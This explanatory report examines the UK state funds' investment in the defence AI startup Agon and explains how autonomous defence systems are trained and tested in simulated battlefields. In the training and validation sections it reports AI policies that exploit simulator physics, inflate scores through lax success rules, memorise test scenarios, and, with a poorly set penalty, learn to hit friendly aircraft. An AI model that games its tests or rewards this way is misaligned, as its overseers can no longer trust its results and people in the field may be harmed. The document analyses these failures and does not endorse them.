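# The UK government's investment in the defence AI company Agon

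## What did the government invest in, and who is Agon?

Agon is a defence AI company based in London, with a second office in Berlin. Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, and Junaid Hussain, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in 2026. The company is building a simulated battlefield, software that imitates terrain, sensors, weapons and opponents. Developers can use it to train and test autonomous defence systems before trying them outdoors. These systems are military machines or programs that carry out some tasks, such as navigation or target recognition, without step-by-step human control. A simple example is a drone that keeps to its route after an enemy has jammed its radio link.

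On 23 November 2026 the UK government announced that two of its investment funds had invested in Agon. The Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, invests in British AI companies. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) buys minority stakes in companies whose technology has both civil and security uses. The Cabinet Office argued in its announcement, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), that the deal would strengthen British capability in defence AI and reduce the country's dependence on overseas infrastructure. It published the size of the whole funding round and the company's valuation, but not how much the state contributed.

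### How a venture round works

A young company with little revenue cannot easily borrow, so it raises money by selling part of itself. In a venture round, it creates new shares and sells them to investors, who hope the shares will be worth many times more some years later. The money normally goes to the company itself. The earlier owners keep their shares, but each holding becomes a smaller percentage of the company because more shares now exist, which investors call dilution.

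Pre-seed and seed rounds fund a startup's first team and an early version of its product. A Series A is the first large sale of shares after that, usually to fund turning the product into a business. One investor, the lead, negotiates the price and main terms, and the others generally join on the same terms.

Agon's investors paid $70 million (about £54 million). The valuation of $450 million (about £345 million) is what the whole company would be worth if every share were worth as much as the newest ones. It is based on a negotiated price for a small part of a private company, and it can be high even if the company has sold nothing.

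A valuation can also describe the company before or after an investment. The pre-money valuation is the agreed worth of the company just before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new cash. Announcements often leave out which valuation is being used, but the buyers' share of the company depends on it.

### The terms of the deal

The government and Agon agree that the Series A raised $70 million, valued the company at $450 million and brought its total funding to $100 million. In its press release, Agon (2026) named Northzone, a European venture capital firm, as the lead investor. The venture firms Lakestar, XYZ, Lux Capital, Global Founders Capital and Speedinvest also took part. David Helgason, Agon's chairman, increased his holding. Roelof Botha, who used to run the American venture firm Sequoia Capital, and the two state funds joined as new investors.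 Agon described the round as one of the year's largest Series A financings in European defence technology.

Agon listed Northzone and the other venture firms as existing investors, and the summary of its English release, *Agon raises $70 million in Series A round* (2026), uses the same wording. The only new investors the company named were Botha and the British government. The investor that led the negotiation over Agon's value therefore already owned part of the company. Such a lead knows the company better than an outsider would, and it pays the agreed price for every new share it buys, but a high price also raises the paper value of the shares it bought earlier. Nexithon Technologies' *Agon Raised $70M to Sell Defence AI a Place to Fail* (2026), a commentary written for investors, presents the $450 million figure as a price set by the market. That market consisted mostly of existing shareholders,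 so the figure is weaker evidence of Agon's value than a bid from a new lead would have been.

Both funds emphasised that they had invested together. An NSSIF spokesperson said, "This is our first investment directly alongside Sovereign AI" (Wraight, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*). Constant treated the choice as an endorsement of Agon's mission.

The available reports leave out several terms that would show what the public bought, including how much each state fund invested. Two days after the announcement, Wraight reported in the news site Financial News that the government does not comment on specific investment figures and regards them as commercially sensitive. Business Quarter's *UK funds join Agon's $70m defence round* (2026) gives no figure for either fund, and neither does Nexithon Technologies' commentary of 24 November. Withholding these figures is the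 Sovereign AI Fund's normal practice. When the fund had invested in only three companies, EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* described all three sums as undisclosed.

The class of shares is also undisclosed. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything if the company is sold for a low price. Suppose the Sovereign AI Fund paid £10 million (about $13 million) and a buyer later acquired Agon for $60 million, less than the $100 million investors have put in. If every investor held preferred shares of equal rank, each would recover 60 cents on the dollar, and the fund would get about $7.8 million. If the fund alone held ordinary shares, it would get nothing. Some indirect evidence suggests that the state bought on the same terms as the private firms. Sovereign AI tells founders on its website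 that it matches the terms of other venture investors, and in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), the fund's co-head, Wise, describes its mandate as investing "on commercial terms". Both statements describe the fund's general practice, and the Agon contract could differ.

No one has publicly disclosed whether either fund received a seat on Agon's board, the right to observe board meetings, or a veto over decisions such as a sale to a foreign buyer. A board seat matters because directors appoint the chief executive, approve the budget and vote on offers for the company. One private investor, Klaus Hommels of Lakestar, joined the board at the time of the seed funding, Tech.eu reported in July. The November coverage doesn't mention a similar appointment for the state, but investors can hold special rights without announcing them.

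Some of this may become public later. Whenever a UK-registered company issues new shares, it must report their number and class to Companies House, the public register. But shareholder agreements, which usually contain vetoes and rights to information, generally stay private.

### How large the state's stake could be

Based on the published figures, the buyers in the $70 million round together received either 15.6% or 13.5% of Agon, depending on whether the $450 million valuation is post-money or pre-money. If it is post-money, Agon was worth $380 million before the deal, and the new shares make up 70 ÷ 450 of the company, or 15.6%. If it is pre-money, Agon was worth $520 million afterwards, and the new shares make up 70 ÷ 520, or 13.5%.

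If each share cost $10, for example, the round would create 7 million new shares. If the valuation is post-money, there would be 38 million shares before the sale and 45 million after it. If it is pre-money, there would be 45 million before and 52 million after. The buyers would hold 7 million shares in both cases, but they would own a smaller fraction of the company in the second.

The wording of the announcements suggests, but doesn't prove, that the valuation is post-money. Agon wrote in the German text of its release that the valuation "now" stands at $450 million, and the Cabinet Office wrote of a round "valuing Agon at $450 million". The calculation also assumes that the whole $70 million bought new shares. Sometimes part of a round buys existing shares from founders or early backers, and nobody has said whether that happened here.

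The 15.6% covers everyone who put money into the round, including Northzone and the other earlier investors who bought more. The state's part must be smaller, and only an estimate is possible. The best basis for one is the range of cheques that the Sovereign AI Fund says it writes, although its published figures differ:

- Sovereign AI's *Our mission*, an undated page on the fund's website, gives a range of £1 million to £20 million for early-stage investments.
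- In April 2026, Tech.eu reported that the fund was generally investing between £5 million and £10 million, usually in seed and Series A rounds.
- The fund's home page, also undated, gives £1 million to £10 million. Sovereign AI's *from investment to sovereignty* has the same upper limit.
- After the Agon deal, Wraight reported that typical equity investments are around £1 million to £10 million, and that each company's circumstances differ.

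The table below shows the estimated stake that each of these amounts would have bought, at the exchange rate of $1.306 to the pound that Financial News showed on 25 November.

| Cheque | In dollars | Share of the $70m round | Stake if $450m is post-money | Stake if $450m is pre-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | $1.3m | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| £5m | $6.5m | 9.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| £10m | $13.1m | 18.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
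| £20m | $26.1m | 37.3% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Based on the widest published range of investment sizes, the Sovereign AI Fund owns between 0.3% and 5.8% of Agon. The range that stops at £10 million lowers the upper end to 2.9%, and it is the better guide because Wraight reported it after the Agon deal. If the fund kept to the £5 million to £10 million that Tech.eu described for this kind of round, its stake is between about 1.3% and 2.9%. A £20 million investment would have been more than a third of the whole round, which is unlikely given that Northzone led it, though not impossible.

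NSSIF's share is harder to estimate because coverage of the deal gives no typical cheque size for that fund. If NSSIF also paid £10 million, which is a guess, the two funds together would have bought 5.8%, as in the last row of the table. They cannot have bought more in the round than the 15.6% that all the buyers share. Nexithon Technologies called the state's contribution "a small public ticket inside a private round", which fits these figures for any cheque in the usual range.

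The percentage will also fall if Agon raises more money and the funds do not invest again. A later round that sold 15% of the company would reduce a 2.9% stake to about 2.5%.

### The founders and the first $30 million

Agon was less than a year old when the government invested. Nexithon Technologies dates Agon's founding to January 2026, which fits Constant's remark at the public launch in late July that the team had spent six months "quietly building".

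Constant, the chief executive, spent 13 years in the British Army. He was then a senior director for Europe at Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons and surveillance systems, and later ran the European defence business of Applied Intuition, an American company that sells simulation software for autonomous vehicles. *Agon emerges from stealth with $30M to build AI training models* (Lunden, 2026), an article in the defence technology publication Resilience Media, describes this career. His job at Applied Intuition is the closest to what Agon is trying to do.

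Hussain has founded several companies, including Iconic, a Google-backed company that applies AI to games, and Cambridge Aerospace, a British firm that specialises in defence against drones. Lunden's sources said in July that Cambridge Aerospace was close to raising $300 million at a valuation of nearly $3.5 billion. Helgason, the chairman, founded Unity Technologies, which makes a game engine, the software that draws a game's world and calculates how objects in it move and collide. Botha, the only private individual Agon named as a new investor, sits on Unity's board and so has a business connection with Helgason. Lunden noted that Helgason's other chairmanships appeared to be in games.

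The wider team includes people from Anduril, Applied Intuition, Google, Helsing, Palantir, Amazon, Havok and Unity, according to Defence Online. Havok makes the physics software inside many video games, and Helsing is a German defence AI company. People in the industry told Lunden that Agon had been trying to hire staff away from other defence technology companies in Germany. Invest in Berlin's *Agon Raises $30M for Military AI Simulation Platform* (2026) reports that Hussain said he chose Berlin for the second office because he has had ties to the city for 13 years and wanted to bet on it with European money. The Cabinet Office presented Agon as a British company, but Agon uses the word "European" far more often than "British" and says it aims to become Europe's AI laboratory for defence.

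Agon came into public view on 29 July 2026 with $30 million in funding, which UKTN's *Agon raises £22.5m to build AI training model for defence* (2026) converted to £22.5 million. Lakestar, 201 Ventures, D3 and private individuals, including Helgason, provided the first $7 million as pre-seed funding. XYZ, Lux Capital and Northzone then led a $23 million seed round, in which the earlier investors also bought more shares. Lunden reported that the American firm Bessemer Venture Partners was also a backer, although Agon had not listed it. In November, Agon named Global Founders Capital and Speedinvest as existing investors, neither of which had appeared in the July coverage. The public list of Agon's owners is therefore probably incomplete, and no source gives the size of any holding.

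The Series A followed in less than six months, according to Tech.eu's *Defence startup Agon raises $70M, with UK's SovAI and NSSIF investing* (2026). Less than four months passed between the July launch and the November announcement. Agon has not published the valuation at which it sold its seed shares, so outsiders can't tell how much the price rose between the two rounds.

### What the new money is for

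Agon plans to hire more engineers and researchers, develop its platform and AI models, and extend its work with industry and government customers, according to Fox and Lion's *Agon raises $70m Series A for European defence AI lab* (2026). Developing its own AI models is the larger change. In July the company presented itself mainly as a provider of the simulated battlefield, where other firms would train their own systems. By November it also intended to train foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks) for machines that act in the physical world. "We have built the gym. Now, we're going to start training athletes", Constant told Tectonic, a defence news outlet.

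Agon could sell access to a test environment to every drone maker. Also building the models that control drones would take much more computing power and might put it in competition with some of those makers. Agon has not said how it will divide the $70 million between the two plans.

Descriptions of the product have also changed. When Agon launched in July, UKTN and Defence Online described a synthetic battle arena in which "autonomous weapon systems learn to fight", with drones, interceptors and intelligent munitions as examples. In November, the Cabinet Office gave milder examples for the same software, introduced with the words "could include". They were AI tools that help defend against drone attacks, and checks that a system still works after an adversary has disrupted its communications. The government's description gives little indication that Agon launched as a training ground for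 weapons.

### What Agon has shown so far

In July Agon named no customers or partners. It said it had developed its technology with early design partners and had signed initial partnerships with "operationally proven" European companies that make autonomous defence systems. A design partner is an organisation that tries an unfinished product and tells the developer what to change. Design partners may pay little or nothing, so having them shows interest in the product but not yet demand at full price. Agon did not offer Lunden an interview or answer her questions. Army Technology repeated the partnership claims and attributed them to the company.

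Invest in Berlin reported that Agon had already tested its systems with selected partners for six months. That is hard to reconcile with a founding date in January and a launch in July, because partners would have been testing the software almost from the day the company began. Constant said that the team had spent six months building and forming partnerships, and Invest in Berlin's stronger claim probably came from that statement.

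Journalists could only guess at Agon's first clients. The Next Web's *Ex-Anduril founders raise $30mn to build Europe’s synthetic battlefield for defence AI* suggested Anduril and Helsing as plausible ones, because Agon's staff had worked there, but added that this was unproven. Lunden also thought that companies with past or present links to the founders were strong candidates. Cambridge Aerospace would fit, since Hussain co-founded it and it works on defence against drones. A contract from a company that shares a founder with Agon would be weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected company.

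The November round brought little new evidence. Business Quarter reported that Agon's technology was still in development and that the company had not publicly identified any customers or disclosed any completed deployments. Nexithon Technologies found no published revenue or contract values. Fox and Lion's account of the company's plans did include a new reference to deepening work with "industry and government customers", and Nexithon Technologies also mentions government customers among Agon's design partners. If that is accurate, at least one government body was already working with Agon before the state invested. Neither account identifies a ministry, a country or a sum, and a design partnership with a defence ministry can involve much less commitment than a purchase.

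Agon has also released no test results, and no outside organisation has reported that a system trained in Agon's software then performed better in the field. The private investors and the two funds may well have seen more evidence before they invested, because venture investors normally inspect the product and speak to its users, but none of them has published what they found.

Agon expects to launch its first products by the end of 2026, according to *Agon Raises $70 Million to Build Europe's Defence AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026). The date is second-hand, drawn from Constant's interview with Tectonic. If it is right, the two state funds will have bought their shares a few weeks before Agon has a product on sale.

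## How are autonomous defence systems trained in a simulated battlefield?

Developers often train a machine to act in a changing environment through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program that controls the machine tries an action, a scoring rule rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This can take millions of attempts, and most early ones fail. In simulation, each failure uses only a little computing time and doesn't risk crashing a real drone.

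Agon has not disclosed its training methods. Its description of an arena where weapon systems "learn to fight" fits reinforcement learning, and published research shows how such training generally works.

### The shortage of trials and data

The Cabinet Office wrote that defence AI currently has to do much of its training in the real world, which is slow and expensive. Nexithon Technologies noted that a live trial uses range time, aircraft and weeks of work, while a simulated one uses computing power. Exercises with military personnel and specialist equipment are also difficult to repeat at scale, according to Business Quarter.

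All three were writing about Agon's funding round, but independent evidence from the United States supports the claim. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reported that most commercial firms could not get access to test sites with the conditions their products might face in the field. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, wanted to change that. European firms may have the same difficulty, though no one has published a comparable finding about them in connection with Agon.

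Data is also scarce. A program that recognises drones in camera images needs many examples, at different distances and in different weather. The Next Web described military data as often classified and scattered across countries that are reluctant to share it. Lunden wrote that this is one reason so many defence companies go to Ukraine, where they can improve their AI with data from live combat. Agon plans to address the shortage by generating data. Tech.eu (2026) reported that the company would supply its customers with training data, and according to The Next Web, a secure simulated environment would also let a country train systems on its own confidential records.

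Simulators still need real data, because programmers have to know how a jammed radio or an enemy drone behaves before they can imitate it. Agon says its simulated adversaries are "drawn from live conflict intelligence", which is the kind of information that governments classify. The company has not said who supplies it.

Two of the product's selling points, the shared scenario library and training on confidential data, may also conflict. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agon's backers argue that every design partner adds scenarios, which makes the library more useful to the next customer. But a government that trains on confidential data may not want to share its scenarios. Agon could keep some scenarios private to each customer, but the library would then grow more slowly.

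Simulation is not the only response to the shortage. Thomas (2026) reported in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering learning from the battlefield in real time. In federated training, each participant keeps its own data and shares only the changes its data made to a common model. This could help countries that want a better model but refuse to exchange recordings.

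### What Agon says it is building

Agon's synthetic battle arena runs on software called the Agon Engine. Fox and Lion listed mass drone attacks and disrupted communications among its scenarios. Nexithon Technologies also listed degraded navigation, such as when a drone loses its satellite positioning signal, and adversaries that adapt. It said there were thousands of scenarios.

*UK defence startup Agon raises $70M to simulate the battlefield* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that weapon makers could use the software to test drones, sea vessels and other robots, and compares it to a simulator for self-driving cars. A battlefield is harder to simulate in one respect, because a military opponent studies the system it faces and looks for conditions in which it breaks down, while other drivers rarely try to make a self-driving car fail.

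Agon made larger claims at the July launch. According to Defence Online, it said the arena would train systems at "machine speed", reduce dependence on live trials, produce reproducible evidence for government buyers, and offer a scale and "operational fidelity" that real-world testing could not. The claim about scale is plausible, because a computer can run far more trials than a test range can. It is harder to accept that a simulation would have greater fidelity than a live trial, which has real weather, sensors and physics. Agon may mean that a peacetime range cannot stage a mass attack or heavy jamming, which would be a narrower and more believable claim.

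The purpose of the planned foundation models is also unclear. Constant's remark that Agon had built the gym and would now train athletes suggests models that control drones and other machines. But in the government's announcement, Constant described foundation models that "allow us to train, test, and evolve autonomous defence systems", and Stanciuc wrote that the new money would pay for AI models that can run tests in many more settings. These descriptions suggest models that are part of the simulation, for example by generating scenarios or playing the opponent. Agon may intend to build both. According to Nexithon Technologies, Northzone uses the term "physical foundation models", which could refer to either.

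Agon appears not to have published a technical paper, benchmark or specification for its software. Lunden noted in July that the launch announcement contained little about how the product works, and the November coverage added scenarios and plans but no measurements. Outsiders therefore can't tell how accurately the Agon Engine models flight, radio signals or sensors. They also can't tell whether the simulated adversaries learn during training or follow scripts based on past conflicts.

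### The training loop

For example, a drone might have to learn to hover above a marker. At each moment the simulator holds a state, a complete description of the simulated world. Here the state includes the drone's position, speed and battery charge, and the wind.

The program that controls the drone, which researchers call the policy, receives an observation rather than the whole state. The observation contains only what the drone's sensors would measure, with realistic errors. In this example, it might be a camera image and an estimate of the drone's speed, with no direct reading of the wind.

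The policy then selects an action, such as giving more power to one motor. The simulator calculates what happens over the next fraction of a second and produces a new state. The developers' scoring rule turns the result into a number, called the reward. For example, the drone could earn 1 point for each step it spends above the marker and 0 for every other step. The cycle repeats until the attempt, called an episode, ends, and the simulator resets for another.

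Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network.
- J(θ) is the average score that a policy with those numbers would earn.
- t counts the steps of an episode, starting from 0.
- rₜ is the reward at step t.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
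- Σₜ adds up the discounted rewards from all the steps.
- E is the average over many episodes, which differ because of chance events in the simulator and in the policy's own choices.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an episode lasts three steps. A drone that reaches the marker at the second step earns rewards of 0, 1 and 1, so its discounted total is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A drone that is above the marker from the beginning earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. After many such episodes, the algorithm makes the actions from the better attempts more likely and those from the worse attempts less likely. One common way of writing this update is:

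θ_new = θ + α∇J(θ)

The gradient, ∇J(θ), is the direction in which a small change to the policy's numbers would raise the average score fastest. The algorithm estimates the gradient from the recorded episodes and moves the numbers in that direction, with the learning rate, α, setting the size of the step. The new policy produces new episodes, and the process repeats.

A low γ can produce a policy that takes a quick gain and neglects what happens later. If a drone makes ten decisions per second and γ is 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. If γ is 0.999, it counts for about 90%. Straford, Reliford and Milligan (2026) made a related criticism of military applications in *From Rules to Reasoning*, arguing that many reinforcement learning systems remain "reactive and myopic" because they optimise local rewards and do not develop higher-level strategies.

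Simulation makes this repetition practical. A developer who runs 1,000 copies of a simulator, each at ten times real speed, collects 10,000 hours of simulated flight every hour, which is more than a year of continuous flying. Detailed physics and realistic camera images slow each copy down, so developers have to balance realism against the number of attempts they can run.

### Opponents that adapt

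A policy that always trains against the same scripted opponent may learn to beat only that script. In self-play, the policy trains against a copy of itself. The opponent improves as the policy does, so the task keeps getting harder without developers having to design stronger opponents.

*The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* (Guzel, 2026), an essay for the simulation company Odyssey, describes several of the best-known AI results from this method. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a program trained against other versions of itself placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. In Dota 2, a team of five programs beat the reigning world champions after playing many decades' worth of games against themselves every day.

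A policy that trains only against its newest copy can cycle through the same strategies without improving overall, even though each version beats the one before it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the current opponent always plays rock, the policy learns to play paper. A copy of that policy then becomes the opponent, so the policy switches to scissors, and after another round it returns to rock.

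Developers reduce this problem by keeping a pool of opponents, made up of older versions of the policy and often other programs trained to find its weaknesses. The software draws an opponent from the pool for each episode, so a new tactic raises the average score only if it doesn't lose too often to the earlier strategies. The StarCraft program trained this way.

Opponents that learn also make training less stable. A policy's actions can stop working when an opponent changes, even if the terrain and physics stay the same. Guzel calls this the central difficulty of training many agents together.

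A further problem for defence is that a simulated opponent learns whatever wins in the simulator. In one experiment Guzel describes, two teams of programs played hide-and-seek. They learned to build forts, use ramps to climb into them and lock the ramps away, and finally exploited the simulated physics in ways the researchers had not anticipated. In a battlefield simulator, similar exploits could lead a policy to spend much of its training defending against a manoeuvre that no real aircraft can perform.

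Agon could use the records of real forces' behaviour in its conflict intelligence to set the starting behaviour of simulated opponents, then use self-play to produce variations. But if the opponents stay close to the records, training prepares the policy for past conflicts, and if they move far from them, they may stop resembling any real enemy. Agon has not said how it balances these risks.

### Varying the simulation and generating sensor data

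No simulator matches reality exactly. If the simulated drone always weighs 1.00 kilograms, the policy may come to depend on that weight and fly badly when the real drone weighs 1.05. Developers therefore vary the simulation at random from one episode to the next, a technique called domain randomisation. The software might draw a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms, along with a wind speed, a motor strength, a level of sensor noise and a delay between command and movement. The best policy is then the one with the highest average score across all these variations, and developers hope that real conditions fall somewhere among them.

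Developers have to choose ranges wide enough to include real conditions, which may fall outside narrow ones, but ranges that are too wide may make the policy overcautious because it has to cope with conditions that never occur together. The method also covers only what developers thought to include. If the simulator does not model rain on the camera lens, the policy gets no practice with it, however widely the wind and the weight vary.

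Instead of setting scenarios at random, a second program can search for ones in which the policy does badly, and training can then concentrate on those. Guzel describes research that already does this for single agents and proposes extending it to teams, with a generator that produces difficult opponents as well as difficult terrain. The generator has to be kept from producing impossible scenarios, because the policy fails those most often and learns nothing from them.

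A simulated battlefield can also produce artificial sensor readings, called synthetic data. For example, the software can create an image of a drone against a cloudy sky and label the drone's position automatically, because it placed the drone there. In real footage, people would have to mark the drone by hand. Developers use the labelled images to train a recognition program, which may then supply part of the policy's observation. They can do the same for infrared cameras and radar, though a realistic radar echo is difficult to calculate because it depends on the object's shape and material and on the angle of view.

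A recognition program may learn to rely on clues that exist only in the simulation. For example, if every simulated bird comes from the same digital model, the program might tell birds from drones by a detail of that model's wings. It would then score well on simulated images but misidentify some real birds.

All of this assumes a simulator whose rules engineers have written. A neural network can instead learn a simulator, called a world model, from recordings. Guzel reports that a system called Dreamer 4 learned a playable imitation of the game Minecraft from recorded video. Agents trained inside that imitation learned to obtain diamonds, a long task with many stages, without playing the real game during training. If Agon's foundation models are meant to generate test settings, they may be world models of this kind. Agon's team has a background in game engines and physics software, which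 would suit a simulator with written rules, but Agon has not said which type it uses.

A learned simulator is least reliable in situations with few recordings, such as combat. To address this problem in its own models, Odyssey uses a program called PROWL, in which an agent explores game environments to find situations that the world model gets wrong. Those errors become new training data. This works for a game because the simulation can be checked against the real game, but a battle cannot be rerun for the same comparison.

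### An interceptor that loses its communications link

Disrupted communications, one of the government's examples for Agon's software, are a well-known problem. In *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023), Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that armed forces should assume communications will fail in some places.

An interceptor is a drone that protects a site by stopping hostile drones before they arrive. An operator sends it information about what is approaching and can tell it to break off. If the radio link fails, the interceptor still has its own sensors, but the operator's last message becomes increasingly out of date, and an aircraft reported as hostile may now be hidden behind a friendly one.

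Before training begins, people have to decide what the interceptor may do without a link. It might continue a task the operator has already approved, wait in a safe area, or return to its base. The simulator can then help find a policy that follows this decision well.

In some training episodes, the simulator cuts the link at a random moment and sometimes restores it later. In others, the link never fails. If the link always failed twenty seconds after launch, the policy could learn to prepare for that moment and would have no useful response to a failure at any other time. The policy's observations include the interceptor's own sensor readings, the last message and the age of that message. The policy also needs memory, because a single camera image can't show where a target was before it went behind a building.

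The scoring rule is the hardest part. Suppose the developers want an interceptor that can cope with losing its link, but they also want it to stay in contact, so they subtract a point for every second without a link. The policy may then learn to stay where reception is good, leaving part of the site unprotected, instead of learning to cope with a lost link.

A score that looks sensible can also lead to the wrong behaviour if a single number is badly chosen. Suppose the interceptor gets 1 point for stopping a hostile drone, gets 0 for breaking off, and loses c points for hitting a friendly aircraft. Suppose also that without the link its sensors identify the target correctly 90% of the time. Its expected score for continuing is then 0.9 − 0.1c, which is positive whenever c is less than 9. With a penalty of 5 points, the policy therefore learns to continue, and it hits a friendly aircraft in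 one out of ten such encounters. With a penalty of 20 points, the expected score for continuing is −1.1, so the policy learns to break off.

More training would not correct the policy with the 5-point penalty, because it already does what its score rewards. Whoever sets the penalty must decide how many friendly losses to accept for each successful defence, and they cannot get that judgement from experiments in the simulator.

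Errors in the simulator can also make a well-chosen penalty ineffective. If identification succeeds 99% of the time in the simulation but less often in reality, the expected score for continuing with a 20-point penalty is 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, so the policy learns to continue. At the real error rate, the same scoring rule would have trained it to break off. If the scenarios contain no friendly aircraft, the penalty never applies. Developers can add a separate, conventional program that blocks forbidden actions whatever the policy selects, but that program may rely on the same uncertain identification.

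### Validation and orchestration

The Cabinet Office wrote that Agon's infrastructure would "train, validate and orchestrate" autonomous defence systems. Agon has disclosed much less about orchestration than about training and validation.

Validation tests whether a trained policy does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it, without changing the policy as training does. For the interceptor, testers would run the trained program through link failures that were not part of its training and count how often it protected the site, broke off or made a dangerous mistake.

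The test scenarios have to be new to the policy. Guzel recounts that researchers who train teams of programs on StarCraft had to replace a popular set of test scenarios because the programs had memorised them instead of learning skills that worked elsewhere. A defence company that trained and tested its drone on the same scenarios in Agon's arena could get an excellent result for the same reason. New scenarios in the same simulator solve only part of the problem, because the physics and the artificial sensor readings still contain the same errors. Business Quarter wrote that success in simulation cannot by itself establish that a system is reliable or suitable for use. How much it can establish depends on experiments with real machines and on the number of tests.

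Agon's two plans could also compromise its independence as a tester. Stanciuc wrote that Agon presents itself as the neutral company in its field, one that arms nobody and gives every weapon maker a place to test. If Agon also trains the models that control weapons, government evaluators could end up judging those models with evidence from Agon's own simulator. An outside body could run the tests or choose the scenarios, but Agon has not announced such an arrangement.

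Orchestration means coordinating many autonomous systems on one task. With ten interceptors and ten approaching drones, the interceptors should not all follow the same target, and if one loses its link, the others have to cover for it. Straford and her co-authors studied a simple version of this problem in a simulated game of capture-the-flag between two teams of three drones. They began with drones that followed fixed rules and then trained them together by reinforcement learning, with added memory. They reported gains in coordination and adaptability.

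Coordination may matter more than the quality of each machine. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that when a German research project simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, the results depended less on the number or quality of the vessels than on how their capabilities worked together. Specialised AI agents also usually beat tactics produced by large language models. Other companies already test teams in simulation, including Lockheed Martin, whose *AI Fight Club* had five teams of AI agents fight four-against-four virtual air battles.

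Agon has said almost nothing about its work on orchestration. In July, Constant said that the company's infrastructure would let European defence "iterate and orchestrate systems at the pace of the threat", and the word appeared again in the government's announcement. It could refer to software that directs groups of drones during an operation, or only to the coordination of many machines inside the simulator. Business Quarter wrote of support for the "operation" of defence AI, which suggests use in the field. Nexithon Technologies instead described Agon's business as validation, not command and control, and contrasted it with Arondite, a British company that makes orchestration software.

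## How far can simulated tests show that a system will work in the real world?

A simulated test directly shows only how a system behaves inside the simulator. Developers can use it to find faults cheaply and reject bad designs, but they can't tell from simulated results alone how often the system will fail in combat, because they also need to know how closely the simulator matches reality in the conditions that affect the system's performance.

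The gap between simulation and reality is the performance a system loses when it leaves the simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write it as:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here π is the policy and J is its average score, first in the simulator and then in the real world. If an interceptor stops 95% of hostile drones in simulation and 70% in live trials, the gap is 25 percentage points. A policy that always fails has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't mean that a system is good. A policy can transfer well from an inexact simulator if it tolerates the differences between the simulator and the real world.

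### Where the gap comes from

Simulated results may not hold in the real world if the simulator's physics is wrong. Simulators rarely model how a battery's voltage drops under heavy load, so a real drone flying at its limits may have less thrust than the simulated one its policy was trained on. *Faster and Better?* (2026) audited robot simulators and found one in which a hammer had a mass of 1 gram, when a real one weighs 600 grams. In the same simulator, more than 60% of the audited places where the code creates movable objects used a default mass of 10 grams. Such objects can look realistic, so an observer would not notice the error in a video of the test.

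Sensor errors are also hard to imitate. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, but real noise changes with temperature, light and motion, and one bad reading often follows another. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes an experiment with programs that play video games, scored on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. A program trained in simulation, on the game's own images, scored below 0.03 when it had to play through a camera. A program trained in the physical set-up scored about 0.49, so the task was difficult but possible.

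Aljalbout and colleagues add that communication in simulation is nearly perfect, while real links have delays and lose data. Simulators also almost never include the safety mechanisms of real machines, such as an automatic stop after a long loss of contact. Agon's scenarios feature disrupted communications, so the company has presumably done more work on this than most robotics laboratories. However, it has not published a comparison with real radio links.

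Other failures come from situations that nobody put into the simulator, including new behaviour by an opponent. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can study it and change their jamming or camouflage. The drone's test results are then out of date, even though the drone has not changed.

Policies can also exploit the simulator's flaws, as the hide-and-seek programs did, so a policy's score in the simulator where it trained is often too high. The rule that defines success can inflate the score too. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that earns credit for pushing a part to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. A battlefield simulator could similarly count a drone as destroyed whenever an interceptor passes within two metres of it.

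Small errors grow when a machine acts on its own observations. If a drone turns slightly less than it did in simulation, its next camera image is also slightly different, and so is its next action. After a few seconds, the real flight may look nothing like the simulated one.

Simulation can also make a system look worse than it is. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on self-driving cars, distinguishes two kinds of error. A simulator creates false confidence when it hides failures that happen in reality, and false alarms when it produces failures that don't. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is more dangerous in a weapon, because soldiers may discover the failure in combat.

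### The AlphaDogfight Trials and the X-62A

In August 2020, an AI program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, which are close-range battles between fighter aircraft. It had already beaten Lockheed Martin's program 16–4 in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, an eight-team contest organised by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe how their employer, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the contest's simulator and a range of computer opponents, from the simplest, which flew straight and level, to the most advanced, which had learned through self-play.

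The trials left out much of real air combat. The programs received perfect information about the state of the fight, but a real pilot must keep finding the opponent. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that the match against the pilot used guns but no long-range missiles. The winner relied on aggressive head-on gun attacks, and according to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said after the match that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact".

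Five wins are also a small sample. A program that wins 55% of its fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty, so the score alone is good evidence only that the program was more likely than not to beat that pilot in that simulator.

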